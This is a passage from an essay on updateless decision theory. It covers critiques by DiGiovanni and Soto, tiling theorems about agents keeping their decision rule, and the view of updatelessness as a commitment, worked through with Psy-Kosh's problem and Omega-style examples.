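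Along with the example of the fifteen-year-old, Dai had pointed out that people don't run a decision theory with a precise algorithm and utility function. They act on ideas, including philosophical ones, so it isn't obvious that they should use whichever prior they have when they change. DiGiovanni agreed that people don't run such a theory, but didn't see how this conflicted with his view. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to fix their choices forever.

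The puzzle is harder for a defender of updatelessness than for DiGiovanni, who can say that an earlier prior binds you only if you actually committed to it. Someone who feels bound by a plan they never made has to explain which plan, and therefore how early a prior to use.

### Learning and coordination

Going back further lets an agent coordinate with more of the people it might have been, but it takes away knowledge that helps the agent choose a plan. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that nobody has found a way to avoid this trade-off. Endlessly many theories update on some kinds of information and not others, and no simple rule picks out the right one.

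Soto is mainly concerned with conflicts between agents. Suppose two companies can each press a claim or give way. If only one presses, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gains 5, and if both press, each loses 50. A company that waits to see what its rival does can always avoid a fight, but a rival that knows this will press and gain 10. Now suppose each company is 95% sure the other will give way. Committing to press then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, against 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for giving way. But if both commit without learning more, each loses 50.

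Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything it likes and react to the news as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but thought the problem remained. The agent has to use its prior to decide in advance whether its action should depend on a piece of information. Agents with different priors may decide differently and so fail to coordinate.

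Yudkowsky's reply works well for ordinary evidence. Suppose a decider's earliest prior gave tails a probability of 80%, making yea seem worth $820. The best plan by that prior can still include "say nay if you learn that the coin is fair", so the early guess does no harm. But this works only if, under the prior, people who call a coin fair are usually right. An agent that plans from before it knew such things may plan poorly for every later piece of news. Another LessWrong reader asked how an agent that plans from before it knew who or where it was could know what it cared about.

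The difficulty is worse for an agent that hasn't had time to think, because its first opinions about mathematics may be almost arbitrary. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) hope to limit the damage by having agents act as though they had updated whenever that is advantageous. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. Every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, but Omega first lets you watch some trial tosses, which suggest that heads has a 95% chance.

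If Omega bases its payment on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, a plan to pay is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50 in the cases where you see them, so you should refuse. If Omega instead bases its payment on how likely you were, before the trial tosses, to pay, averaged over everything you might have seen, your willingness to pay after these tosses also earns money in worlds where the trial tosses came out differently. Tails had a 50% chance before the trial tosses, so paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = $40.50 by the same measure, and you should pay.

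The same distinction applies to the ten deciders. Suppose they all watch trial tosses that suggest a 90% chance of tails. An updateless group then says yea, because yea is worth $910 in the worlds with that evidence, and what they answer after seeing it has no effect in other worlds. Being picked also makes a decider 90% confident of tails, but the group's shared plan also affects worlds where the organizer picked someone else. The group can therefore learn about the coin without updating on who gets to decide.

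A reader of Soto's post suggested a simpler boundary, where an agent updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. Thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by its own standards. The agent would lose money in counterfactual muggings based on digits of pi, but the reader expected these to be rare and thought an agent who saw one coming could make a specific commitment.

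### When updateless agents keep their own rule

Updateless agents ought to pass the test that updating agents fail, because they already act as they would have wanted to commit to acting. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this and knew of no earlier published proof. They ask whether an agent would want, at one time, to change how it acts at another, and say that a property "tiles" if the agent never has a reason to remove it.

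By their first theorem, an agent using UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole map from observations to actions, never does strictly better by modifying itself. The theorem requires a fairness assumption, that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. Without this, the environment could punish agents for keeping their decision rule. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, and by the fairness assumption the two are worth the same.

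Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. A single calculation chooses everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision it can't predict. Real agents can't do such a calculation and have to work some things out as they go.

They therefore turn to UDT1.0, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red in the other round, red is the better choice. Pressing green in both rounds would earn more, so such an agent has a reason to modify itself.

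The second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Psy-Kosh's problem can violate the assumption. If ten numbered people all expect one another to say yea, changing one line of the plan to nay lowers the expected donation from $550 to $130, although changing all ten lines would raise it to $700.

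A third theorem requires the agent to reason about itself more realistically. It need not know what it will do later, only that it will follow UDT1.0. In exchange, Demski and colleagues assume that:

- each self-modification changes the response to one other observation and can't set off further modifications;
- forcing a response is worth exactly as much as already being going to give it;
- the agent expects its later choice to do at least as well as the best combination of two responses;
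- the response that looks best separately is also best in combination.

They consider the third of these rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present all the results as mathematical sketches.

If these results hold up, an agent that is already updateless has no reason to stop, at least where the assumptions are realistic. That is an advantage over updating, but DiGiovanni could accept every theorem, because the theorems concern whether an agent would keep the rule it already has. Someone who has always updated may still ask why they should adopt an updateless rule.

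### Updatelessness as a commitment

Another proposal gives up the claim that updateless choices are rational when you make them. On this view, decision theory identifies the rational choice, and a separate subject, "commitment theory", studies how people should bind their later selves to choose differently. You make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, so you don't have to prepare for each problem separately. Keeping it means cooperating with your past self, or being loyal to them.

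A decider who made this commitment years ago would say nay without a meeting, even if they had never heard of Psy-Kosh's problem. They could agree with DiGiovanni that yea is better by their present credences and still feel bound to say nay.

The proposal is meant to make even extreme cases easier to understand. Suppose Omega has left you two transparent boxes. Taking the right one will cover your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. Omega leaves the left one empty if it predicts that you will take it, but you can see a live bomb inside. Omega errs like this only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Beforehand, you might have accepted that tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, in which case UDT would have you take the box with the bomb. On the commitment view, you needn't call this choice rational, because you are keeping a promise you made to yourself and have been extraordinarily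 unlucky.

Whether people can make such a promise is a psychological question. The proposal compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early, which sometimes works. DiGiovanni's warning about intentions applies, because someone who could still take the other box may not have committed to anything, and then can't count on the benefits of commitment. The question about priors also remains, since what would have been good to commit to depends on whose probabilities one uses.

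Its supporters think that everyone should commit as soon as possible. For future problems, that is the original argument from self-modification. But a decider may think of the commitment only after the organizer has picked them. If it covers the present round, then by their updated figures it costs the charity $210, and they would do better to say yea first and commit afterwards.
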